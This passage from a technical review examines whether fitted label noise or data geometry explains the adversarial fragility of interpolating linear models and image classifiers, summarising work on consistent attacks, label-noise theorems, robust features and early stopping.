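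Bubeck and Sellke do give some support to the stronger reading, however. Their remarks on ImageNet suggest that models may lack robustness mainly because they are too small, and they cite several experiments in which larger networks were much more robust. Hao and Zhang cite other experiments in which greater capacity reduced robustness.

In the earlier linear example with 10,000 weak directions, no robust linear fit exists even though the number of parameters is about a hundred times what the law requires. There are 100 training examples, noise of variance 1 and 10,001 parameters. For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, the reciprocal of the largest variance replaces $d$ in the law. The largest variance here is 1, so the law rules out only Lipschitz constants below $\sqrt{100/10{,}001} \approx 0.1$, up to constants. The minimum-norm interpolator has a Lipschitz constant of about 3.3,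 the smallest of any linear function that fits the data exactly.

Linear models fail here because they have the same slope everywhere. To fit one noisy label, a linear model has to change its predictions along a whole direction of the input space. A nonlinear model can confine the change to the neighbourhood of one training input. Take the larger version of the example, with 10,000 examples and $10^8$ weak directions, in which the linear fit has a length of about 32. The training inputs are about 4.5 apart. Adding to the true function a bump of radius 2.2 at each training input, with a height equal to the noise on its label, gives an exact fit. The largest noise value is about 4, so the Lipschitz constant is at most about $1 + 4/2.2 = 2.8$. A typical test input is also about 4.5 from every training input, so an attack of radius 1 cannot reach a bump, and under that attack the fit is exactly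 as robust as the true function. (These figures are calculated here.)

This fit includes all the noise that makes the linear model fragile. The same noise is harmless to a sufficiently flexible function in high dimension, so Hao and Zhang's conclusion that fitted noise causes the fragility depends on the model class. But the construction takes about $10^{12}$ numbers to describe, and training would not necessarily find it.

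Whether training finds a robust solution depends on the model. Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari and co-authors, who use their own measure of sensitivity, about two kinds of large model. Random-feature models, which train only the output weights of a network and leave its hidden weights at random values, remain fragile however many parameters they have. Networks in the NTK regime become robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$, if their activation function gives the same output for $t$ and $-t$. On the clustered data that Frei and colleagues study, however, gradient descent can converge to a fragile two-layer network, whatever its width.

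## What each side counts as robust

Much of the dispute between the noise and geometry explanations comes from different tests of robustness. Hao and Zhang ask whether adversarial risk stays bounded as the data grow. Donhauser and colleagues ask whether a regularized estimator does better than the exact fit. For a classifier, a third test is whether an adversary can flip the decision without changing the true label. The noiseless fit to 250 examples in 1,000 dimensions is robust by only the first test. Its risk is bounded under Euclidean attacks, but a ridge estimator has lower robust risk, and when the fit is used as a classifier, small label-preserving changes flip its decision on most inputs.

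### Boundedness depends on how the adversary measures distance

Any single fit has finite risk, so the boundedness test applies to a sequence of growing problems. If these problems keep four dimensions per example, the noiseless fitted vector keeps a length of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the true vector, so it passes the test for attacks of a fixed Euclidean radius. The noisy fit also passes, because its expected squared length tends to $0.25 + 0.33\sigma^2$, so fitted noise is not harmful by this test in this example either.

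Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, find that attacks limited in Euclidean length and attacks limited in each coordinate can behave in fundamentally different ways. The reason lies in the norms of random projections, and the noiseless interpolator is such a projection. Suppose the true vector is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to $\alpha$. The true value then changes by at most $\alpha$. The prediction changes by up to $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute parameter values, which is about 11, because the perpendicular component of length 0.433 spreads over 999 coordinates. (This and the other figures for the report's running examples are calculated here.)

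That sum grows like $\sqrt d$, so the noiseless fit fails the boundedness test under coordinatewise attacks. If the true vector instead has 1,000 entries of equal size, the sum is about 13 for the interpolator and 32 for the true vector. Hao and Zhang's argument that a noiseless fit is robust because it is a projection therefore depends on the Euclidean norm. Ribeiro and Schön also derive conditions under which the adversarial error grows without limit as features are added, while the ordinary test error goes to zero.

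### When a consistent attack exists

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give an exact condition for the classification test. The true score of an input is $x^\top\theta^*$, and without label noise its sign is the true label. The fitted classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top\hat\theta$. They call an attack consistent if it flips the predicted class and leaves the true score unchanged, and inconsistent if it changes the true score.

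Within radius $\alpha$, a consistent attack can change the fitted score by at most $\alpha\|\hat\theta_\perp\|$, where $\hat\theta_\perp$ is again the component of $\hat\theta$ perpendicular to the truth. An attack therefore exists exactly when

$$\alpha\,\|\hat\theta_\perp\| \ \ge\ |x^\top\hat\theta| .$$

This condition does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. The vulnerable inputs lie within $\alpha\sin\varphi$ of the fitted decision boundary, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$. For an unrestricted attack, the distance is $\alpha$. If the attack is limited in another norm, $\|\hat\theta_\perp\|$ is replaced by the smallest dual norm of $\hat\theta - \mu\theta^*$ over all numbers $\mu$. For coordinatewise attacks, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values.

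For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the fitted score is normal with variance $\hat\theta^\top\Sigma\hat\theta$, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{a consistent attack exists}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat\theta_\perp\|}{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top\Sigma\,\hat\theta}}\right) - 1 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example with 250 examples, the perpendicular component has length 0.433 and the whole vector 0.5, so at radius 1 the fraction is 0.866. A consistent attack then exists for about 61 per cent of inputs, although radius 1 is only 3 per cent of the length of a typical input, which is about 32.

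An unrestricted adversary uses the whole vector, so on isotropic inputs the fraction equals $\alpha$ for every linear classifier. At radius 1, the adversary can flip 68 per cent of decisions for both the fitted classifier and the true one.

### What counts as an error

The 61 per cent includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, and for about 25 of those 61 percentage points the attack would correct the prediction. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore define three error measures. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius makes the prediction differ from the input's label. The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that preserve the true score. The consistent boundary error keeps that restriction and counts only inputs that the classifier originally gets right, so the consistent robust error is the sum of the ordinary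 error and the consistent boundary error.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), had already separated definitions that researchers often treat as equivalent. An attack can succeed by changing the classifier's prediction, by making it differ from the original input's true label, or by making it differ from the altered input's true label. On natural images these usually coincide, because small changes do not alter what an image shows and the classifier is mostly right to begin with. In the linear example, at radius 1, they do not:

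| What counts as an error | Noiseless interpolator | True classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from the original prediction | 68% | 68% |
| Prediction differs from the original true label (robust error) | 75% | 68% |
| Prediction differs from the altered input's true label | 87% | 0% |
| Robust error, if the true label must stay the same | 74% | 0% |
| Robust error, if the true score must stay the same (consistent robust error) | 70% | 0% |
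| Same, counting only inputs classified correctly at first (consistent boundary error) | 36% | 0% |

Depending on the definition of robustness, the true classifier is either perfectly robust or wrong on two thirds of inputs. Hao and Zhang set aside several earlier results on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness because the true function in them was not robust, a judgment that depends on the definition. The table also shows that preserving the score is a stricter requirement than preserving the label, so Vilucchio and colleagues describe their consistent measures as lower bounds on label-preserving vulnerability. The difference here is about four percentage points.

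*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires only that an adversarial perturbation leave the true label unchanged, so the true labelling has no adversarial perturbations. It also excludes altered inputs that fall outside the input domain, because a classifier need not label those. If the domain is the subspace that contains the data, this rule excludes all the off-subspace attacks that Melamed and colleagues studied. Such a narrow domain would be hard to defend for photographs, because a person still sees the same object in an imperceptibly altered photograph.

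### The ridge comparison reverses for a classifier

In regression, some ridge penalty lowers the robust risk of the noiseless fit for every positive radius. But for a linear classifier on isotropic inputs, the consistent robust error at a given Euclidean radius depends only on the angle between the fitted and true vectors, and grows with that angle. With noiseless labels, no ridge penalty can reduce the angle, so none can lower this error.

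The ridge penalty that is best for regression at radius 0.4 widens the angle from 60 to 61 degrees. At radius 1, the wider angle raises the consistent robust error from 69.7 to 70.4 per cent. The exact fit is therefore worse than the ridge estimator as a regression but slightly better as a classifier.

Vilucchio and colleagues split the misalignment between a fitted vector and the true one into an algorithmic gap, which a better estimator could remove using the same data, and a statistical gap, which remains even for the best possible estimator. For the true vectors they consider, the statistical gap never closes at a finite ratio of examples to dimensions, so consistent attacks always exist for some inputs. A sparse or discrete true vector can be an exception, because enough examples may identify it exactly.

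In the case with 250 examples, the whole gap is statistical if every direction of the true vector was equally likely beforehand. The noiseless labels determine the projection exactly but contain no information about the other 750 dimensions. The classifier is fragile because it has too little data, and a looser fit would not help. But in Donhauser and colleagues' experiments with coordinatewise attacks, part of the gap is algorithmic, because training with a penalty on the same data gives a lower robust error than the maximum-margin classifier has.

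Vilucchio and colleagues recommend regularizing with the norm dual to the attack's norm, which limits the perpendicular component. For a linear classifier, this helps only if it changes the direction of the weight vector, because shrinking the whole vector reduces both sides of the existence condition by the same factor.

### Accurate fits, with and without noise

Accurate fits can be fragile, as can inaccurate ones like the noiseless interpolator in 1,000 dimensions, which misclassifies a third of unaltered inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, for isotropic data and an attack radius that is a fixed fraction of the input's length, the probability of a consistent attack approaches one as the dimension grows, unless the classifier is perfectly aligned with the truth.

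Suppose, for example, that the interpolator is fitted to 98,000 noiseless examples in 100,000 dimensions. It recovers 98 per cent of the true vector's squared length, its standard risk is 0.02, and as a classifier it is wrong on 4.5 per cent of inputs. A consistent attack of radius 10, again about 3 per cent of the input's length, can change its prediction by 1.4. The attack raises the expected squared error from 0.02 to about 2.3 and can flip the predicted class on 84 per cent of inputs.

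The interpolator in this example still passes Hao and Zhang's test, because its vector is at most as long as the true one. By their standard the effect is again mild, because an unrestricted attack of radius 10 changes the true value by 10. But if only consistent attacks count, the interpolator is both accurate and fragile, even without noise.

Fitted noise can reduce robustness much more when the input variances are unequal. Vilucchio and colleagues consider variances that fall as a power of the direction's rank, with the truth along the direction of highest variance. A classifier with errors in low-variance directions is then more vulnerable than one with errors of the same length in high-variance directions. Its errors add little to the spread of the scores, so more inputs are within the adversary's reach. With 1,024 directions, variance proportional to $1/i$ in direction $i$, and a correlation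 of 0.5 with the truth, moving the errors out of directions 2 to 11 and into the remaining ones has the same effect as enlarging the attack by 26 per cent.

Fitted noise accumulates in just these weak directions. The existence formula allows a comparison between the isotropic example and the earlier one with 100 examples, one strong direction and 10,000 weak ones. The table gives the share of inputs open to a consistent attack of about 3 per cent of the input's length:

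| Training data | Noiseless labels | Noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 examples, 1,000 equal directions | 61% | 66% |
| 100 examples, one strong and 10,000 weak directions | 3% | 27% |

In the isotropic data set, almost all of the vulnerability exists without noise. In the data set with one strong direction, noise raises the share of vulnerable inputs about tenfold, while the error on unaltered inputs is still only 3.5 per cent. By the same test of robustness, geometry matters more in the isotropic data set and noise matters more in the other.

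### Extra features and a restricted adversary

Vilucchio and colleagues also study whether overparameterization makes consistent attacks easier. In their latent-variable model, a hidden input $z$ with $d$ coordinates determines the label, and the learner sees $p$ features $x = Fz + u$, where $F$ is a fixed matrix and $u$ is random noise. If $p$ is larger than $d$, the first $d$ features are noisy copies of the hidden coordinates and the rest contain only noise. Earlier results show that, in the limit of large $n$, $d$ and $p$, such a model is equivalent to a two-layer network in which only the output weights are trained.

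The adversary changes $z$, not the features directly. A consistent attack exists when

$$\alpha\,\|(F^\top\hat\theta)_\perp\| \ \ge\ |x^\top\hat\theta| .$$

Weights on the pure-noise features add to the spread of the scores, but the adversary cannot exploit them because changing $z$ does not change those features. Vilucchio and colleagues relate this to the conditions for benign overfitting, in which many unimportant directions absorb the noise. Hao and Zhang's adversary can attack those directions, so the two papers can reach different conclusions about overparameterization without contradicting each other.

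In simulations with 500 hidden coordinates and optimally tuned adversarial training, the effect of adding features depended on the error measure. The robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about constant or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. These trends are compatible because extra features improved ordinary accuracy, which leaves fewer errors before an attack but more correct predictions for the attack to overturn. All three errors fell with more training examples, and no single number of features was best for every amount of data.

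A two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units, trained on data from the same model, showed the same pattern. The number of features rose from 1,000 to 16,000, with two to four examples per hidden coordinate and an attack radius of 0.05, about 5 per cent of the length of $z$. In tests on images of digits and footwear, the boundary error again rose with overparameterization, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples. The labels in these image tests came from a linear classifier fitted to random features of the images, so the tests are only weak evidence about networks trained on the original labels.

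Vilucchio and colleagues also predict that both consistent trends reverse when there are extremely many features, with the consistent robust error rising and the boundary error falling. This prediction is doubtful because it comes from an expansion in which the classifier's alignment with the truth vanishes and its error on unaltered inputs approaches 50 per cent. The trained vector is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and a positive weight, and it stays aligned with the truth however many noise features there are. Under a strong ridge penalty the weights are nearly equal, and with two examples per hidden coordinate the error on unaltered inputs approaches about 23 per cent. The simulated trends do not depend on this expansion.

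The model also does not separate noise from geometry. The label is an exact function of $z$, but the learner receives only noisy features, so part of each label cannot be predicted from them and acts as label noise.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Several of the competing claims are compatible. Fitting noise can make a linear regression arbitrarily sensitive to Euclidean attacks, and a penalty can also improve a fit to noiseless data under consistent attacks. Peng and Yang ask only whether interpolation is *one* of the potential sources of fragility, so a positive answer would not rule out others.

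Coordinatewise attacks can make a noiseless linear fit arbitrarily sensitive, and consistent attacks can flip most decisions of an accurate noiseless classifier. Hao and Zhang's broader conclusion, that a lack of robustness is due to overfitting noise, therefore does not hold under every test. Noise can still matter despite the noiseless results of Donhauser and colleagues, as the example with one strong direction shows.

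The remaining disagreement is about how much each mechanism contributes to the fragility of networks in practice. In a linear model, one can compute the perpendicular component with and without label noise, but one can't do this for an image classifier because nobody knows the true function. Other mechanisms may also contribute. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions for different features overlap. Attacks can exploit the resulting interference in small models and in vision transformers, a common type of image network. The experiments show that such overlap is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't show whether it is necessary or when it matters more than other causes.

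## Whether noisy labels explain the fragility of trained classifiers

Nobody can calculate how much of an image classifier's fragility comes from fitted noise, but experimenters can add wrong labels to its training data and measure the effect. Added wrong labels make networks more fragile, often by more than any theorem requires. Human annotators' errors do much less harm, and networks remain fragile even when few or no labels are wrong.

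### The region around a wrong label

A classifier that fits every training label predicts the wrong class at each mislabeled training example. If such an example lies within the attack radius of a test input, an adversary can move the input onto it and change a correct prediction into a wrong one. This holds for any type of classifier and any training method. Peng and Yang use the same step to prove their lower bound for regression.

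A short calculation gives the share of inputs exposed in this way. Suppose each of $n$ training labels is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. Let $p$ be the probability that a random training input falls within the attack radius $\alpha$ of a given test input. If all inputs that close have the same true class, the probability that at least one wrong label is within reach is

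$$1-(1-\eta p)^n \approx 1-e^{-n\eta p}.$$

For inputs spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, $p$ is $\pi\alpha^2$, ignoring the edges. The formula then gives these values (calculated here, not taken from a paper):

| Training examples | Share of wrong labels | Attack radius | Share of inputs exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 98% |
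| 10,000 | 1% | 0.025 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Only the expected number of wrong labels, $n\eta$, matters, so ten times as much data has the same effect as ten times the noise rate. The effect of the radius depends on the dimension $d$, because $p$ is proportional to $\alpha^d$. In a ten-dimensional cube, with 1 per cent of labels wrong and a radius of 0.05, it takes nearly $3\times10^{14}$ examples to expose half the inputs. Clustered data require far fewer. If the inputs form 100 equally common clusters, each narrower than the attack radius, then $p$ is 0.01 in any dimension, and 10,000 examples with 1 per cent of labels wrong expose 63 per cent of inputs.

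Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, gave an early argument that noisy labels make interpolating classifiers fragile. Each wrongly labelled example has a small "basin of attraction" around it where the classifier predicts the wrong class. Their theorem assumes that inputs can fall anywhere in a bounded domain and that every input has some chance of a wrong label. For any distance, however small, a large enough training set makes it almost certain that every point in the domain lies within that distance of a misclassified point. The classifier can still be accurate, because the basins can shrink fast enough for their total probability to tend to zero. This would explain why random changes to an input rarely produce adversarial examples while a targeted search finds them easily.

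The size of the misclassified region around a wrong label depends on the classification rule. Suppose $d+1$ training inputs form the corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions) and only one of them has a wrong label. Belkin and colleagues compare two rules in this setting. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about $1/d$ of the simplex, while linear interpolation between the corners misclassifies $1/2^d$. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about a tenth and a thousandth. Linear interpolation is far more accurate on random inputs, but an adversary who can move an input to the wrongly labelled corner can make either rule misclassify it.

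### Networks trained on added label noise

The theorem of Belkin and colleagues does not specify how many examples are enough. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) gives a number for data concentrated in a limited number of balls of radius $r$, where each ball holds a minimum share of the data and contains only one true class. With enough examples, every ball is likely to contain a wrong label, and an attack of radius $2r$ then succeeds on every input in the balls. For 100 equally likely balls and 1 per cent of wrong labels, 76,000 examples are enough to guarantee this with 95 per cent probability.

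Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task. They created 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255, or about 0.25, per pixel. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not tell the copies of an image apart well enough to fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network fitted every label, and its adversarial error rose much faster than its test error. At a pixel variance of 1, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while the adversarial error rose considerably.

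However, the wrong labels must have changed the network's predictions far from the mislabelled training images, because these attacks did not work by moving test images onto them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 before the noise is added, two noisy copies of the same image at variance 1 differ by more than 0.25 in about 86 per cent of their pixels, so the attack cannot turn one copy into another.

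Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on the full MNIST data. As they randomized more labels, adversarial error rose sharply while ordinary test error rose slowly. They also compared training methods after giving 15 per cent of the images random labels. Standard training fitted all the labels, but adversarial training failed to fit 997 examples, 994 of which had randomized labels.

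Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robust training avoids memorizing some label noise. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 9,000 received random labels. One in ten of these would be right by chance, so about 8,100 were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues also found several wrongly labelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Standard training fits these labels, but neither adversarial training nor TRADES, a related method that trades accuracy against robustness, fits any of the examples they show. However, they found these images by inspecting the robust networks' training errors by hand, so they could not have found wrong labels that those networks had fitted.

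Robust training also fails to fit unusual images that are correctly labelled. A ResNet-50 trained against Euclidean attacks of radius 1 correctly classified 86 per cent of its training images and 82 per cent of its test images, compared with 99.98 and 95 per cent after standard training. For some test images misclassified only after robust training, Sanyal and colleagues found a nearly identical training image that the robust network had also failed to fit. A robust network's training errors therefore do not reliably identify wrong labels.

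### The choice of representation

Sanyal and colleagues describe a second cause of fragility that applies even when every label is correct. Standard training favours simple decision boundaries, and these can pass closer to the data than more complicated ones. In one of their examples, the inputs lie near points with whole-number coordinates, such as $(a, a)$ for one class and $(a, a+1)$ for the other. A straight line separates the classes, but it can stay at most about 0.35 away from all these points. A classifier that finds the nearest whole-number point and checks whether the sum of its coordinates is odd or even has a boundary 0.5 away from every point. Both classifiers fit the data and are accurate, so the difference in robustness comes from how each represents the input.

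Another theorem combines the two causes. The inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. Classifiers restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit the wrong labels, and the one with the fewest training errors is perfectly accurate and robust. Classifiers that can label any collection of intervals can fit every wrong label without losing accuracy on new inputs, but every such exact fit has an adversarial error of at least 10 per cent. A model's representation can therefore affect whether it fits the noise.

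Sanyal and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on real images from CIFAR-100, one with the dataset's 100 class labels and the other with labels for broader groups of those classes. They then added up the first network's scores within each group. The network trained on the 100 classes had a lower adversarial error at every attack strength they tried. Both networks learned from the same images, so the finer labels probably led to a better representation.

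Sanyal and colleagues state that removing noisy labels alone would not make networks robust. Their main experiments support this indirectly, through the comparison on CIFAR-100 and synthetic data with correct labels. Those experiments do not include a network trained on a cleaned version of a standard data set.

### How many wrong labels the theorems require

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove the assumption that the data form balls of a single class. Take any bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\alpha/2$ it takes to cover the region. If

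$$n \ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu/4$.

The proof uses whichever class holds at least half of the region's data. It discards the balls that contain less than $1/(2N)$ of that class, and the remaining balls still hold at least half of it. A training set of the stated size probably includes a mislabelled point in every remaining ball. Any two points in a ball of radius $\alpha/2$ are at most $\alpha$ apart, so every input in these balls is open to attack. The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice, first when choosing the class and then when discarding balls.

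If the region is the whole cube of possible MNIST images and the attack can change each pixel by 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the required sample size $n$ is about $10^{784}$. Counting the covering cubes exactly lowers the exponent to about 548. Yet in experiments, label noise has a strong effect with about 50,000 images.

Real images occupy only a small part of the cube, which would reduce the requirement. Paleka and Sanyal use results on CIFAR-10 to check whether this reduction could be large enough. For a DenseNet121 network to reach an adversarial error of 80 per cent, about 70 per cent of the labels had to be wrong at an attack radius of 0.001, but only 10 per cent at 0.004. In the theorem, a fourfold increase in radius offsets a $4^k$-fold reduction in noise when the data have $k$ dimensions. The observed sevenfold reduction therefore implies $k \approx 1.4$, which is unrealistic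 for photographs and far below the estimates that Haldar and colleagues report.

No sharper theorem can hold for all exact fits without further assumptions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier that fits $1.01^d$ noisy labels and whose adversarial risk tends to zero as $d$ grows. This classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the wrongly labelled points. The strong effect of noise in experiments must therefore depend on the data or on which exact fit training produces.

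Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the role of this selection with data on a line in the plane. One classifier fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line. Another uses T-shaped regions, which are narrow where they meet the line but wide just above it. Both are accurate on the line, but an adversary can make the second misclassify many inputs it had classified correctly by moving them up into the wide part of a T. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, about $1/\eta$ training examples include enough wrong labels to make a constant share of the inputs vulnerable to this attack.

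Paleka and Sanyal found a similar shape in small networks trained on 50 points with three coordinates, the third of which barely varied. After they flipped 10 per cent of the labels, a move of at most 0.04 along the third coordinate could change the predicted class almost anywhere. Moves in the other two coordinates changed it only near the mislabelled points. They note that this resembles the dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues. In this example, the geometry of the trained solution enlarges the wrong region that noise creates.

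One conjecture is that, for networks with one hidden layer, the required number of examples grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons. A proof would bring the theory much closer to the experiments.

### Human labelling errors

The theorems and most of the experiments assume uniform noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal show that uniform noise is close to the worst case. An opponent who chooses which points to mislabel can make at most about twice as many inputs vulnerable to attack as uniform noise does, if the attack radius is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor in the uniform case.

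Human errors are less evenly spread, because people are more likely to mislabel unusual images. Suppose half of all inputs come from 10 common groups and the other half from 10,000 rare ones, with each group narrower than the attack radius. With 10,000 training examples, 100 wrong labels spread uniformly expose about 50 per cent of all inputs, nearly all of them in the common groups. If all 100 wrong labels fall in rare groups, they need expose no more than 0.5 per cent. (These figures are calculated here; Paleka and Sanyal prove a general result of this kind.)

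To compare human label errors with uniform noise, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by majority vote among three people. About 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained ResNet34 networks to an exact fit on these labels, on the original labels, and on labels with the same rate of uniform noise. On both data sets, uniform noise increased adversarial risk more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled were also less typical of their class than average, as measured by how much a network's performance on an image depends on having seen it in training.

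The CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence against natural label errors as the main cause of fragility. Adding 9 per cent of human errors had little effect, and this was not because the attack already succeeded on every image, since uniform noise made the network measurably worse. Errors of the same kind in the original labels would have to be far more harmful than the added ones to explain why networks trained on those labels are fragile. The comparison does not rule out label errors as the main cause, because the original labels are not perfectly clean and their errors may be of a different kind.

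Results on clean data also suggest that noisy labels do not fully explain this fragility. When Donhauser and colleagues removed difficult images from MNIST, robust accuracy still dropped late in training. Frei and colleagues prove that networks can be fragile on clustered data with no wrong labels.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that classifiers are fragile because standard training rewards every feature that helps predict the label, including those that an adversary can reverse with a small change to the input. This explanation involves neither wrong labels nor overfitting. The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ of the input, and calls it useful if it correlates with the label $y = \pm1$, so that $\mathbb E[y f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is robust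 if the correlation stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input.

An example, with numbers calculated for this report, shows why an accurate classifier would use such a feature. Suppose the first coordinate of an input has mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and standard deviation 1. The second coordinate has mean $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ and standard deviation 0.005. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84 per cent of the time, and an attack of radius 0.02 hardly affects it. The most accurate classifier uses the score $x_1 + 400x_2$ and is right 98.7 per cent of the time, but the same attack reduces its accuracy to 9 per cent. More data would not help, because this is already the best classifier for unaltered inputs. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian classes with a given total variance, this kind of vulnerability is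 smallest when the inputs vary equally in every direction.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a network trained only on adversarially altered images labelled with their target classes. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy when the targets were random and 43.7 per cent when all images from the same original class had the same target, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by chance. In the second case, a network that relied on what people see in the images would nearly always have been wrong. The alterations must therefore have carried information about the target class that also applies to ordinary images. An alteration that merely moved an image towards an isolated wrong label should not carry such information. Shamir and colleagues later explained the experiment with the dimpled manifold model.

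Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two in the same way, then gave the altered image the training image's label. Standard training on the new set produced a considerably robust network. They take this as evidence that the fragility is a property of the data as well as of the training method.

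Several replies in 2019 questioned how much these experiments establish:

- Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, finds that faint traces of robust features in the altered images can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target experiment he examines. This objection has less force when the targets are fixed, because robust features then point to the wrong class.
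- Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trains a network on unaltered images that all have wrong labels, and it still generalizes to correctly labelled test images. Good test accuracy after training on wrong labels is therefore not proof that someone has added fragile features to the images.
- Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructs adversarial examples that come from quirks of one classifier and not from properties of the data.

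Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this last possibility, writing that their findings do not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some fragile features respond to small patterns that occur together with robust features, so fragile and robust features are not always separate.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeat the main experiment and get similar accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. When they build the training sets from attacks that do not transfer to other networks, the accuracies fall to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, which is about chance. This supports Nakkiran's claim that a second kind of adversarial example exists.

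To estimate how common each kind is, they train four more copies of a network from different random starting values. If an attack on the first network also changes the average output of the copies, they attribute it to features of the data. If the average barely changes, they call it a bug. For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6 per cent of successful attacks with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel moved the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. The share was 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among weak attacks, while stronger attacks mostly use features that all the copies share.

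However, this test cannot distinguish predictive features from fitted noise. The copies learn from the same training labels, including any wrong ones, so an attack that exploits a wrong label could affect all of them and count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks, which is more informative because it tests whether what the attack adds also predicts the labels of ordinary images.

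Crawford and colleagues also find that training on the set of robust features gives limited protection. A network trained this way kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for a standard network and 83.2 per cent for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. They conclude that the network had learned fragile features again from images meant to exclude them. Changing the data therefore removes only part of the fragility, and the training method still matters.

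### Cleaning the labels

A direct test would correct the wrong labels in a standard data set, train the same network on both versions, and compare their adversarial errors. A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this, though one may exist. Recent work on related questions measures something else:

- *Step-E* (2025) removes examples with a high loss during training. On the human-labelled version of CIFAR-100, this raises test accuracy by more than seven percentage points over standard training, but the reported gain is for unaltered images.
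- Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that combining several noisy labels for each example can lead to the best classifier in cases where training on the raw labels does not. By robustness they mean that this still works when the training loss is slightly wrong for the task, not that the classifier withstands altered inputs.
- Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, test a training loss against both wrong labels and adversarial attacks, and report improvements on three image data sets. Their method changes the loss and leaves the labels as they are, so the gains do not show how much of the fragility came from wrong labels.

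A study that cleans the labels would also have to correct them instead of deleting the examples that are hard to fit. Deletion would remove unusual but correctly labelled images too, so any change in robustness could come from their absence.

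## Whether stopping short of an exact fit restores robustness

A training method can avoid fitting wrong labels exactly without removing them from the data. A ridge penalty does this in linear regression, and it can improve robustness with or without label noise. Early stopping, the usual method for neural networks, ends training before the network has fitted every label. In theory, it makes very wide networks as robust as any estimator can be. It also helps deep image classifiers, but most of their fragility remains.

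### Early stopping in very wide networks

Hou and colleagues also analyse their NTK networks before training has converged. Training is gradient flow on noisy labels, from a network whose output is zero everywhere. If $K$ is the kernel matrix of the training inputs and $k(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and those inputs, the prediction after training time $t$ is

$$\hat f_t(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-tK/n}\big)\,y .$$

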